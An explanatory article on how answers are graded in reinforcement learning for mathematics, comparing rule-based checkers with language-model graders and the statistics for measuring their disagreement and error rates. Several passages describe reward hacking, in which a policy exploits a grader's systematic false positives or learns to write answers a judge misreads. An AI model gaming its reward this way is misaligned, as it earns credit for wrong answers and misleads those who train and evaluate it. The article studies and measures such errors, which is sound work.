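# Generative graders and rule-based answer checkers in reinforcement learning for mathematics: how they disagree and what the disagreement does to the reward

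## How answers are graded when a model is trained on mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics problem, an automated grader compares each attempt's final answer with a stored answer, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

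The grader may be a program with fixed rules or a second language model. Its verdicts are the only feedback the model in training gets on its answers, but the two kinds of grader sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same answer. When that happens, one of them is wrong, and if the developer is using that one, training either rewards a mistake or discourages a correct answer.

### The training loop

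Researchers call the model in training the policy, each complete response it writes a rollout, and the stored answer the reference answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) give a simple example in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*. The problem is to solve 2x + 3 = 7 for x. The policy subtracts 3 from both sides, divides by 2 and gives 2 as its final answer. The reference answer is also 2, so the reward is 1; any other number would have received 0. The intermediate steps do not affect the reward, because the grader compares only the final answers.

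Real training runs repeat this too many times for people to do the marking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained without any worked solutions from people. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, which makes about 5.3 million graded rollouts across mathematics, coding and logic. Over that run, the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. It earned a separate reward for keeping its reasoning between the right tags.

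The step from rewards to learning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in an earlier paper on mathematics. GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each rollout into an advantage $A_i$ by comparing it with the rewards of all $G$ rollouts on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is how far a rollout scored above or below its group's average, measured in units of the group's spread. Training makes every word of a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the change small, training limits how much one update can gain from shifting a rollout's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

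Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts earn the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other twelve about −0.6. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups this extra weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division for that reason, though the policy would then learn less from hard problems with a few correct answers. If all sixteen rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

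A verdict therefore matters only relative to the other verdicts in its group. When a grader wrongly rejects a correct rollout and accepts another in the same group, the rejected rollout gets a negative advantage, and the update pushes the policy away from it.

### Inside a rule checker

A rule checker works in three steps. It extracts the final answer from the rollout, normalises it, and compares it with the reference.

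A checker usually extracts the answer by searching for a marker. The one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) takes the last expression inside a `\boxed{}` command, which comes from the typesetting language LaTeX. The prompt includes an instruction for the policy to put its result there. If the policy writes a correct answer outside the box, the checker has nothing to compare with the reference answer.

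Normalisation removes differences in notation that don't change an answer's mathematical meaning. *CWM* (2025), Meta's technical report on a language model for code, lists typical operations: replacing strings, converting Unicode mathematical symbols to LaTeX, and rewriting LaTeX expressions in a standard form.

Checkers can then compare the answers in several ways, and many try these in order of how much computation they need. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes a three-stage reference cascade. It first checks whether the two strings are identical. If not, it evaluates both as numbers and accepts them if they differ by less than one part in 10,000. If that fails too, it uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to try to establish that the expressions are equal. Each stage has its own risks. For instance, the numerical tolerance allows for rounding, but it also lets 10,001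 pass against a reference of 10,000. The checker in *CWM* instead builds a growing set of expressions equivalent to the policy's answer and another for the reference, and accepts the answer if the two sets share a member. For matrices and intervals, it repeats the procedure on the parts.

Rule-based checkers differ a good deal in practice. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared three popular ones. The checker in the training library Verl mostly matches strings and does not interpret LaTeX. The Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify library interpret LaTeX, so they can recognise some answers as equal even when they are written differently.

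A checker can also crash, run out of time or fail to parse its input, and so neither accept nor reject the answer. Xin argues for counting these cases separately when auditing a checker, since they need a different repair. A training program that rewards only acceptance treats them as rejections, so a correct answer that crashes the checker gets the same zero reward as a wrong one.

### Inside a generative grader

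A generative grader replaces the comparison step with a language model. Huang and colleagues print the prompts they used. The fuller one contains the problem, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the rollout. The model must review the problem, compare the two answers, explain step by step whether they are equivalent, and finish with a boxed 1 if they are or a boxed 0 if they are not. A program then reads the boxed number and uses it as the reward.

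The grader is given the reference answer and only has to judge whether the model's answer is equivalent to it, which is normally much easier than solving the problem. Designs differ in what else the grader sees. Huang and colleagues left the problem out of the prompt for small models without special training as graders, because these models tended to overthink. Other designs give the grader the whole response instead of the extracted answer.

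Unlike a generative grader, a discriminative grader is a model that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. xVerify, one of the models compared by Huang and colleagues, works this way. Some developers, however, use "generative" for any language model that outputs a verdict, even a single word.

A hybrid grader runs a rule-based checker first and calls a model only when the checker rejects an answer. The answer earns the reward if either one accepts it, so the model can correct the checker's wrong rejections but not its wrong acceptances.

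A scalar reward model estimates how good a response is without comparing it to a reference answer. It is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, and it typically learns which of two responses people or another model preferred. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 such pairs of responses to score helpfulness.

Most graders for mathematics give a reward of 0 or 1, although the training loop doesn't require this. Xiao and colleagues use the policy's probabilities to assign partial rewards. On a problem whose correct answer is 14, their method gave a reward of 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and almost 0 to 94. It is debatable whether a near miss in arithmetic deserves a third of a mark, which a binary grader cannot give.

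### Two answers, two graders

Huang and colleagues give a problem about two acute angles in which the policy must find β. The reference answer is π/4. The policy answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule checker rejected it. The two strings have nothing in common, and a checker that discards the degree sign would compare 45 with roughly 0.785. To accept the answer, the checker would need a rule for converting degrees to radians, which a programmer would have to think to include.

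The same paper reports giving the pair to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained on the larger model's outputs. The small model multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4, checked the conversion in the other direction and returned a 1, marking the answers as equivalent. It did this without needing a rule written for this case. The same flexibility can make a grader accept wrong answers. If a problem asked for the angle in radians and the policy wrote 45 with no unit, the answer would be wrong, but a grader that assumed a missing degree sign would accept it.

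The second pair is 12/36 and 1/3, which Xin attributes to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* as an example of an answer that a checker marks wrong. A string match rejects it. A cascade should accept it at the second stage, since both fractions equal 0.333…, and SymPy would reduce one to the other anyway. In Xin's audit, however, the reference cascade failed to parse any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions and returned no verdict on them, while Math-Verify in its default LaTeX setting accepted them all. The problem is therefore a weakness of particular programs, unlike the problem with 45°, which comes from missing knowledge. A generative grader should handle the fraction easily, since it only has to divide the top and bottom by 12.

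It is not obvious whether 12/36 deserves the reward, since a teacher who asked for lowest terms would mark it wrong. In Xin's paper, the audit treats an unreduced fraction as a rewrite that preserves meaning, but the discussion lists unreduced fractions among "mathematical non-equivalences". Some disagreements between graders are of this kind, and better parsing will not settle them.

### Names for the errors

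A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, like the 45° above. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward that the grader pays, which gives the two error rates

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1).$$

The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is thus a share of the wrong answers, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ a share of the correct ones. Youden's J, which is one minus both rates, combines them in a single number. Many papers report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so recall is simply $1 - \rho^-$. An invented batch of 100 rollouts shows how these fit together:

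| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 correct answers | 34 | 6 |
| 60 wrong answers | 1 | 59 |

In this example, the grader rejects 6 of the 40 correct answers, so its false-negative rate is 15% and its recall is 85%. It accepts 1 of the 60 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Of the 35 answers it accepts, 34 are correct, so its precision is 97%. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, marks a harder batch in which only 10 of the 100 answers are correct, it accepts on average 8.5 correct answers and 1.5 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 85%. Precision measured on one policy or set of problems therefore should not be applied to another without checking how many answers were correct.

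All of these definitions depend on what the designer means by correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant for valid reasoning, a right answer that the policy reached through a faulty argument is a false positive. When a grader looks only at the final answer, designers usually treat a correct final answer as enough.

Error rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Following a distinction by Egashira and colleagues (2026), Gupta and Joshi call an error random when its chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic when it depends on some feature of the problem or the response. If a grader reverses one verdict in ten by chance, its errors are random. The rejection of 45° is systematic, so over many updates, rollouts that give angles in radians will earn more reward and the policy will drift towards radians. That drift is harmless, but a systematic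 false positive is more worrying because it rewards the policy for a particular kind of wrong answer. If the policy can produce the feature that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it, the error is exploitable, and researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

The error corrupts the training reward, so that reward alone cannot reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore also tracked an oracle reward. At each saved checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them, and asked GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to grade the answers against the references. A training reward that climbs away from the oracle reward is a sign that the policy has found something to exploit. The oracle is a more trusted grader, but it also makes errors.

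### Which grader developers choose

DeepSeek used rules to grade R1's mathematics and gave two reasons in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers had seen policies hack neural reward models during large-scale training, and retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. Even for general tasks, where they did use reward models, they limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. But the reward models that the paper describes in detail produce scalar scores without a reference answer to check against. A generative grader that has the reference answer does a narrower task, so DeepSeek's experience is a reason for caution about such graders but does little to show that they would fail in the same way.

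Rule-based checkers work well for short answers in a standard form, but much less well for others. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". A typical rule-based checker accepts "No" but rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic". The same problem arises in mathematics when the answer is a long formula, a set or a function instead of a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which trains models on such answers, found that a strong model grader matters more as answers become harder to verify. According to the paper, either kind of grader is adequate when the data consists mostly of numerical competition answers.

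Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that some developers use rule-based checkers and others use generative graders. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a plain rule checker for mathematics that applies basic normalisation, compares answers in SymPy, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Meta's *CWM* also uses rules, but gives the reward if either its own checker or Math-Verify accepts the answer. This is a simple way to reduce false negatives, but it lets in the false positives of both checkers.

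For science and mathematics problems, the Chinese company Meituan replaced rules with a generative grader that writes out its reasoning, according to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025). The developers wanted a grader that could handle complicated expressions and recognise a² − b² and (a + b)(a − b) as the same answer. They used its written reasoning to find out why it made mistakes and improve it. On their own human-labelled test set, it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a model that answered only true or false and 80.9% for rules. These accuracy figures do not distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

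DeepSeek has since adopted generative grading for some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still treats simple rules as adequate for tasks that are easy to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, it replaces scalar reward models with a generative reward model that scores responses against written criteria, and the policy itself serves as that model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists more computing power for graders as one of three ways it scales up training, but this is for long tasks and not specifically for mathematics.

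The choice of grader also affects published scores, because developers need one to evaluate finished models too. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports AIME results graded by Math-Verify without a language model, and says they are more conservative than those of the Artificial Analysis Index, which uses language models as judges.

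## How agreement between two graders is measured, and what it can reveal

A developer can easily measure how often two graders disagree by running both on the same rollouts and counting the differences, without knowing which answers are correct. Estimating each grader's error rate from that count is harder, because someone has to decide which grader was right in each disagreement, and because both graders may be wrong when they agree.

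### The table of verdicts

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 rollouts, a rule checker accepts 400 and rejects 600. A generative grader marks the same rollouts and accepts 395 of those 400 and 80 of those 600.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 395 | 5 | 400 |
| Rules reject | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of rollouts on which the two graders give the same verdict, here (395 + 520)/1,000, or 91.5%. The other 85 rollouts are the disagreement set. If the checker crashes and returns nothing, the rollout counts as rejected in this table, as it does in training.

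Signed disagreement is the share of rollouts that only the model accepts minus the share that only the rules accept. Here it is 8.0% − 0.5%, or +7.5 percentage points, so the model is the more lenient grader overall. It also equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, 47.5% and 40.0%, so a developer can calculate it from the average rewards without matching up individual verdicts. But opposite disagreements cancel. If each grader accepted 40 rollouts that the other rejected, signed disagreement would be zero even though the two differed on 8% of the batch.

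Raw agreement has a different problem. Two graders that both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if their verdicts have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement $a$ with the agreement $a_c$ that two unrelated graders would reach by chance if they accepted answers at the same rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_c}{1 - a_c}$$

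In the example, two unrelated graders would both accept with probability 0.40 × 0.475 and both reject with probability 0.60 × 0.525, so they would agree with probability 0.505. Kappa is then (0.915 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.83. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how many answers are correct. Suppose that on a much harder batch the rules accept only 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and the model accepts 18 of these plus 20 others. The graders now differ on 22 rollouts, a quarter as many as in the earlier batch, and agreement is 97.8%. But because both reject almost everything, they would agree on 94.4% by chance, so kappa falls to 0.61.

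To check the labels in their test set, Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 1,000 examples and found a kappa of 0.93 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98. If the errors ran about equally in both directions, these figures imply that roughly 70% of the answers were correct and that GPT-4o and the human judges differed on about 3%. This is good evidence for using GPT-4o as the oracle on similar answers, but the same labeller with the same error rates would get a lower kappa on a batch where few answers are correct. Readers can calculate any of these statistics if a paper prints the four counts in the table.

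### From disagreements to error rates

None of the statistics so far shows which grader is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose a careful human judge checks all 85 disagreements. Of the 80 answers that only the model accepted, 50 are correct, so the rules wrongly rejected 50 and the model wrongly accepted 30. Of the 5 that only the rules accepted, 4 are correct, so the model wrongly rejected 4 and the rules wrongly accepted 1.

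Calculating rates also requires the total number of correct answers. If the graders are right whenever they agree, that total is 395 + 50 + 4 = 449, which leaves 551 wrong answers.

| | False negatives | False positives | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 50 of 449 (11.1%) | 1 of 551 (0.2%) | 0.89 |
| Model | 4 of 449 (0.9%) | 30 of 551 (5.4%) | 0.94 |

The model makes fewer mistakes, 34 against 51, and has the higher J, but it accepts thirty times as many wrong answers. We can't tell from these counts whether that trade-off is good for training.

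The adjudication also shows that signed disagreement alone supports few conclusions. The model accepted 75 more rollouts than the rules did. Correct answers account for 46 of the difference (50 − 4) and wrong answers for the other 29 (30 − 1). Signed disagreement would still have been +7.5 points if all 80 of the rollouts that only the model accepted had been correct, or if none had. Before adjudication, the rules' false-negative rate could have been anything from zero to 16.8%, even assuming that the two graders are never wrong about the same rollout.

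The rates make it possible to separate the effect of difficulty on kappa from the effect of changes in the graders. If both graders behave as before on correct answers and on wrong answers, but the share of correct answers falls from 44.9% to 4.5%, agreement rises from 91.5% to 94.1% while kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.55. Kappa could therefore rise steadily as the policy improves, even if neither grader gets better.

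The counts are also less precise than they would be with 1,000 independent rollouts, because rollouts on the same problem tend to fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts of the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. This correlation is 0 when failures within a group are unrelated and 1 when the whole group fails or passes together. At 0.53, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that 1,000 rollouts in groups of eight provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. Using more problems with fewer rollouts each would give a better estimate for the same adjudication effort.

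### How the disagreement rate relates to the error rates

There is an exact relation between how often two graders disagree and how often they are wrong. A verdict is either accept or reject, so whenever two graders disagree, exactly one of them is mistaken. Write $e_r$ for the share of all rollouts on which the rules err, $e_m$ for the share on which the model errs, and $e_{rm}$ for the share on which both do. The rules err alone on $e_r - e_{rm}$ of the rollouts and the model errs alone on $e_m - e_{rm}$. Adding these gives the disagreement rate $d$:

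$$d = e_r + e_m - 2e_{rm}$$

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives the same identity in terms of agreement, for classifiers of any kind. In the worked example, the rules are wrong on 5.1% of rollouts and the model on 3.4%, never on the same rollout, so they disagree on 8.5%. All three percentages are shares of all rollouts, unlike the false-positive and false-negative rates.

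The identity gives a lower bound on error without anyone having to decide which grader was right. The two graders' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, so if they disagree on 8.5% of rollouts, at least one of them has an error rate of 4.25% or more. The identity gives no useful upper bound, because two graders that were wrong on every rollout would agree perfectly.

The identity also works in the other direction, from known errors to disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports the mistakes of a rule checker and a model grader on answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, gave to the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The rule checker made 52 errors, all false negatives. The model grader made 249, of which 168 were false positives. The paper divides each count by all 500 items,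 which is what the identity needs, but it means the 33.6% reported for the model grader's false positives understates its false-positive rate. The overall error rates were 10.4% for the rule checker and 49.8% for the model grader. Both can't have been wrong on more than 10.4% of the answers, so they must have disagreed on between 39.4% and 60.2%. A developer could have told from a disagreement rate that high, without checking any answers, that something was badly wrong.

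### Errors that both graders make

The last term of the identity is the difficult one. Every joint error adds to both graders' error rates and nothing to their disagreement.

One example in the same paper is a joint error, although the paper uses it to illustrate a failure of the rules. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, when each has a one in five chance. The policy answered 0.028672, which exactly equals the reference answer of 448/15625. The rule checker rejected this, and according to the raw record, so did the model grader, while the Math-Verify library accepted it. A comparison of only the first two graders would have counted this error as agreement.

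Wrong reference answers are the most serious source of joint errors. If the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the dataset has 14, a rule checker and a generative grader that each compare answers perfectly will both reject 12 and reward 14. Improving either grader doesn't fix this, and an adjudicator who works from the same reference will agree with them. Extraction can also cause joint errors when the generative grader receives only the answer that the rule checker extracted from the rollout, because an extraction mistake then affects both graders.

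Suppose some references in the worked example's dataset are wrong, so that 30 of the 520 shared rejections are really correct answers and 10 of the 395 shared acceptances are really wrong. The table of verdicts, agreement, kappa and signed disagreement all stay the same, but the rules' false-negative rate rises from 11.1% to 17.1%, and the model's rises from 0.9% to 7.2%. The model's original low rate depended almost entirely on the assumption that shared verdicts are right.

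The rate of wrong references varies by dataset. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human marks on individual steps of mathematical solutions, and in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Neither figure covers final answers in mathematics. They also describe a more relevant study, in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. The researchers found that 16.4% of these answers were correct, and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. That percentage combines bad references with ordinary false negatives, so it doesn't estimate the rate of either.

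The same problem arises in evaluating medical tests. In a practice called discrepant resolution, a study uses a better test to recheck only the cases on which two tests disagree, and assumes the two tests are right when they agree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with this practice.

A judge can find errors that both graders make by also checking a random sample of their agreements, solving each problem without looking at the reference. If the judge checks 100 of the 915 shared verdicts in the example and finds no errors, the true error rate among the 915 could still be as high as about 3%, or 27 rollouts, at the 95% confidence level. If all 27 were correct answers that both graders had rejected, the rules' false-negative rate would be 16.2%. The agreements therefore need a good deal more checking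 than the small number of errors found would suggest.

### Adding a third grader

With two graders, the identity is one equation with three unknowns. Platanios and colleagues show that adding a third grader allows an exact solution if errors are independent, meaning that the chance of two graders both erring is the product of their separate error rates. There are then three pairwise agreement rates and only three unknown error rates. The method also requires each grader to be right more than half the time, because replacing every error rate $e$ with $1 - e$ produces the same agreement rates.

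*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects that this is the wrong kind of independence, and *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) also calls the solution incorrect. Graders that err independently do so separately among the correct answers and among the wrong answers, so their joint error rate usually differs from the product of their overall error rates. For example, if two rule checkers never accept a wrong answer, each independently rejects 20% of correct ones, and half the answers are correct, then each checker errs on 10% of the batch. They err together on 2% of it, whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 1%.

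The objection is correct for graders like these, whose false negatives far outnumber their false positives. The effect here is modest, though, since the formula of Platanios and colleagues would give an error rate of 8.8% instead of 10% for three such checkers.

Dependence between the graders' errors is the larger obstacle. Platanios and colleagues recognise that most classifiers make related errors, so they propose choosing, from the error rates that fit the observed agreement, the set that makes the errors as close to independent as possible. On their two datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true error rates. The method is a poor fit for mathematics graders that share an answer key, because wrong reference answers make the graders' errors related, and the method favours solutions with as little dependence as the data allow. Using several language models doesn't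 help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Estimating false negatives from a sample of rejections

Human adjudication is too slow to repeat at every training step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes a faster procedure. The rule checker marks every rollout, and the training program sends each rejected rollout, with probability $q$, to a small language model to be graded again. The paper calls this an appeal, sets $q$ to 0.1 and uses TinyV, a grader with 1.5 billion parameters. The training program uses the second grades to estimate how often the rule checker rejects correct answers, then uses that estimate to correct the policy's updates.

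If the model overturns $k$ of the appealed rejections, the estimated number of false negatives among all rejections is $k/q$. Writing $A$ for the number of rollouts that the rules accepted, the estimated false-negative rate is

$$\hat\rho^- = \frac{k/q}{k/q + A}$$

The denominator is the estimated number of correct answers, which is the sum of those the rules accepted and those they missed. The paper's main text mistakenly prints $k$ in place of the whole sum. With $k$ as the denominator, the rate always equals $1/q$, or 1,000%, whatever the data, apart from the effect of tiny constants that prevent division by zero. The appendices have the correct formula.

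In the worked example, the rules reject 600 rollouts, so about 60 go to appeal. The model accepts 80 of the 600, so it should overturn about 8 of the 60. Dividing 8 by the appeal rate of 0.1 gives 80 estimated false negatives, and the estimated false negative rate is 80/480, or 16.7%. The true rate is 11.1%. The estimate is too high because it counts the model's 30 false positives as correct answers that the rules missed.

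The estimate is also subject to sampling noise. If chance produces 5 overturned rejections instead of 8, the estimate drops to 11.1%, and if it produces 11, the estimate rises to 21.6%. The batch in the example is about the size of one training step in the paper, which uses 128 problems with 8 rollouts each. The program therefore keeps a running average that gives each new step a weight of one tenth. Averaging removes much of the noise but does not reduce the bias.

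A model grader inflates the estimated number of false negatives by accepting wrong answers and deflates it by rejecting correct ones. The estimate divided by the true number equals the model's recall divided by its precision, both measured on the answers that the rules rejected. In the example, this is 1.0/0.625, or 1.6.

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B averaged a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.51 across four datasets. Dividing recall by precision gives a ratio of about 0.6, so the model would have reported only about 60 false negatives for every 100 that existed. A grader trained for the task, called general-verifier, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86, a ratio of about 0.96. Most of the models they tested would have made the rule checker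 look better than it was, the opposite of what happens in the worked example. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a grader is accurate, because it means only that the grader makes about as many errors in one direction as in the other.

Because the procedure never re-examines answers that the rules accept, it does not estimate the rules' false-positive rate and assumes this rate is negligible. One of the paper's additional experiments used a larger grader, CompassVerifier-3B, to audit samples of both accepted and rejected answers, which yields estimates of both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

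### Correcting for the model's own errors

If the model's error rates are known, one can remove the bias. The method comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply it to language models that act as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers in some set and $p$ the share that the model accepts. The model accepts a fraction $1 - \rho^-$ of the correct answers and $\rho^+$ of the wrong ones, so

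$$p = (1-\rho^-)\,\theta + \rho^+(1-\theta) = \rho^+ + J\theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{p - \rho^+}{J}$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. In the worked example, the set is the 600 rejections and the model accepts 13.3% of them. It wrongly accepts 30 of the 550 wrong answers among them, or 5.5%, and misses none of the correct ones, so J is 0.945. The formula gives $\theta$ = 8.3%, which is 50 of the 600. Putting 50 in place of 80 in the estimator gives 50/450, or 11.1%, as it should.

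Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge's raw acceptance rate overstates accuracy when the true share of correct answers is below $\rho^+/(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$ and understates it when the share is above that crossover. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers ($\rho^+$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($\rho^-$), the crossover is at 75%. In the worked example, it is at 86% for the model and 1.6% for the rules, so on almost any realistic batch the model will overstate the policy's accuracy and the rules will understate it. Here the model gives 47.5% and the rules give 40.0%, while the true accuracy is 44.9%.

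*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* applies a correction of this kind to TinyV. On appealed rejections, TinyV accepted 93% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. The correction lowered the estimated false-negative rate of the rules only from 78.5% to 78.0%. Figures from a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy help explain the small change. One in ten rejections was appealed, and appeals made up 9.3% of all rollouts, so the rules were rejecting about 93% of rollouts. TinyV overturned 27% of the appeals. With so many rejections overturned, a 3% false-positive rate adds little to the estimate, and the correct answers TinyV missed offset part of that.

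A false-negative rate of 78% is surprisingly high for a rule checker, but the estimate would still be about 68% if TinyV's false-positive rate were 15% and the other figures stayed the same. Correcting for the grader's errors matters more when few of the rejected answers are correct. On the 600 rejections in the worked example, a grader with TinyV's error rates would accept about 63 answers, of which 16 or 17 would be wrong. The uncorrected estimate of the false-negative rate would then be 13.6%, compared with a true rate of 11.1%.

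The correction divides by J, which magnifies any error in the other numbers. With a J of 0.2, an error of one percentage point in $p$ becomes an error of five points in $\theta$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable when J is small. The correction also requires a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly.

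Measuring the judge's error rates also requires checking a calibration set by hand. Lee and colleagues calculate that for the judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, and a raw acceptance rate of 30%, it takes about 200 hand-checked answers to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. Calibration is harder for the appeals procedure because few rejected answers are correct. In the worked example, 100 randomly chosen rejections would contain about 8 correct answers, far too few to measure how often the model misses them. Lee and colleagues suggest first checking a pilot set of ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

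The calibration answers should come from the same pool as the answers being estimated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, where a model's errors may concentrate on high-risk posts, so a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates and makes the correction wrong too. Rule-rejected answers are also a selected pool. Many of the correct ones were rejected because they are written in an unusual form, which may well make them harder for the model to grade. If so, error rates from a general test of the model would be too low for these answers.

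Another approach, PPI++, starts from the hand-checked answers and uses the model only to refine the estimate. As described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compares it with other methods, it takes the share of correct answers in the hand-checked sample and adds some multiple of the difference between the model's acceptance rate on the whole set and on the sample. Suppose people check 100 of the 600 rejections and find 8 correct, while the model accepts 13 of those 100 and 13.3% of the full 600. With a multiple of one, the estimate is 8% plus 0.3 points, or 8.3%. This calculation doesn't divide by J or require separate estimates of the model's two error rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be more precise, but show that they can become biased when the calibration and test sets differ, for instance in how many answers are correct. The Rogan–Gladen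 formula still works despite that difference, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both sets.

A judge's error rates may change during training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for answers from several models requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. A policy in training is in effect a new model after every update, and if it learns to write answers that the judge misreads, the old calibration no longer applies. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

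## Tests of rule checkers against known answers

To measure a checker's error rates, researchers need answers whose correctness they know. Huang and colleagues labelled answers that models had written, so the test resembles training, but its results depend on the labels. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their value. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites is certainly wrong, but a model in training might never write its answer that way.

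### Answers that models wrote

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. Some responses came from Qwen2.5 models that write short solutions, and the rest came from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. The human check that gave a kappa of 0.93 used two volunteers and 200 answers from each mathematics dataset, plus 200 from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of general-science questions. Kappa was lowest, at 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and on the science questions.

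Three rule checkers then marked the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the largest of the distilled models. The table gives their recall.

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

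Precision was about 0.99 or higher on all four mathematics datasets, so an answer that passed the rules was almost certainly right. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers accepted, can still be somewhat higher than 1%. Math-Verify's precision on Skywork-OR1 was 0.988, and if about two-thirds of the answers there were correct, it accepted roughly 2% of the wrong ones. It rejected 12% of the correct ones.

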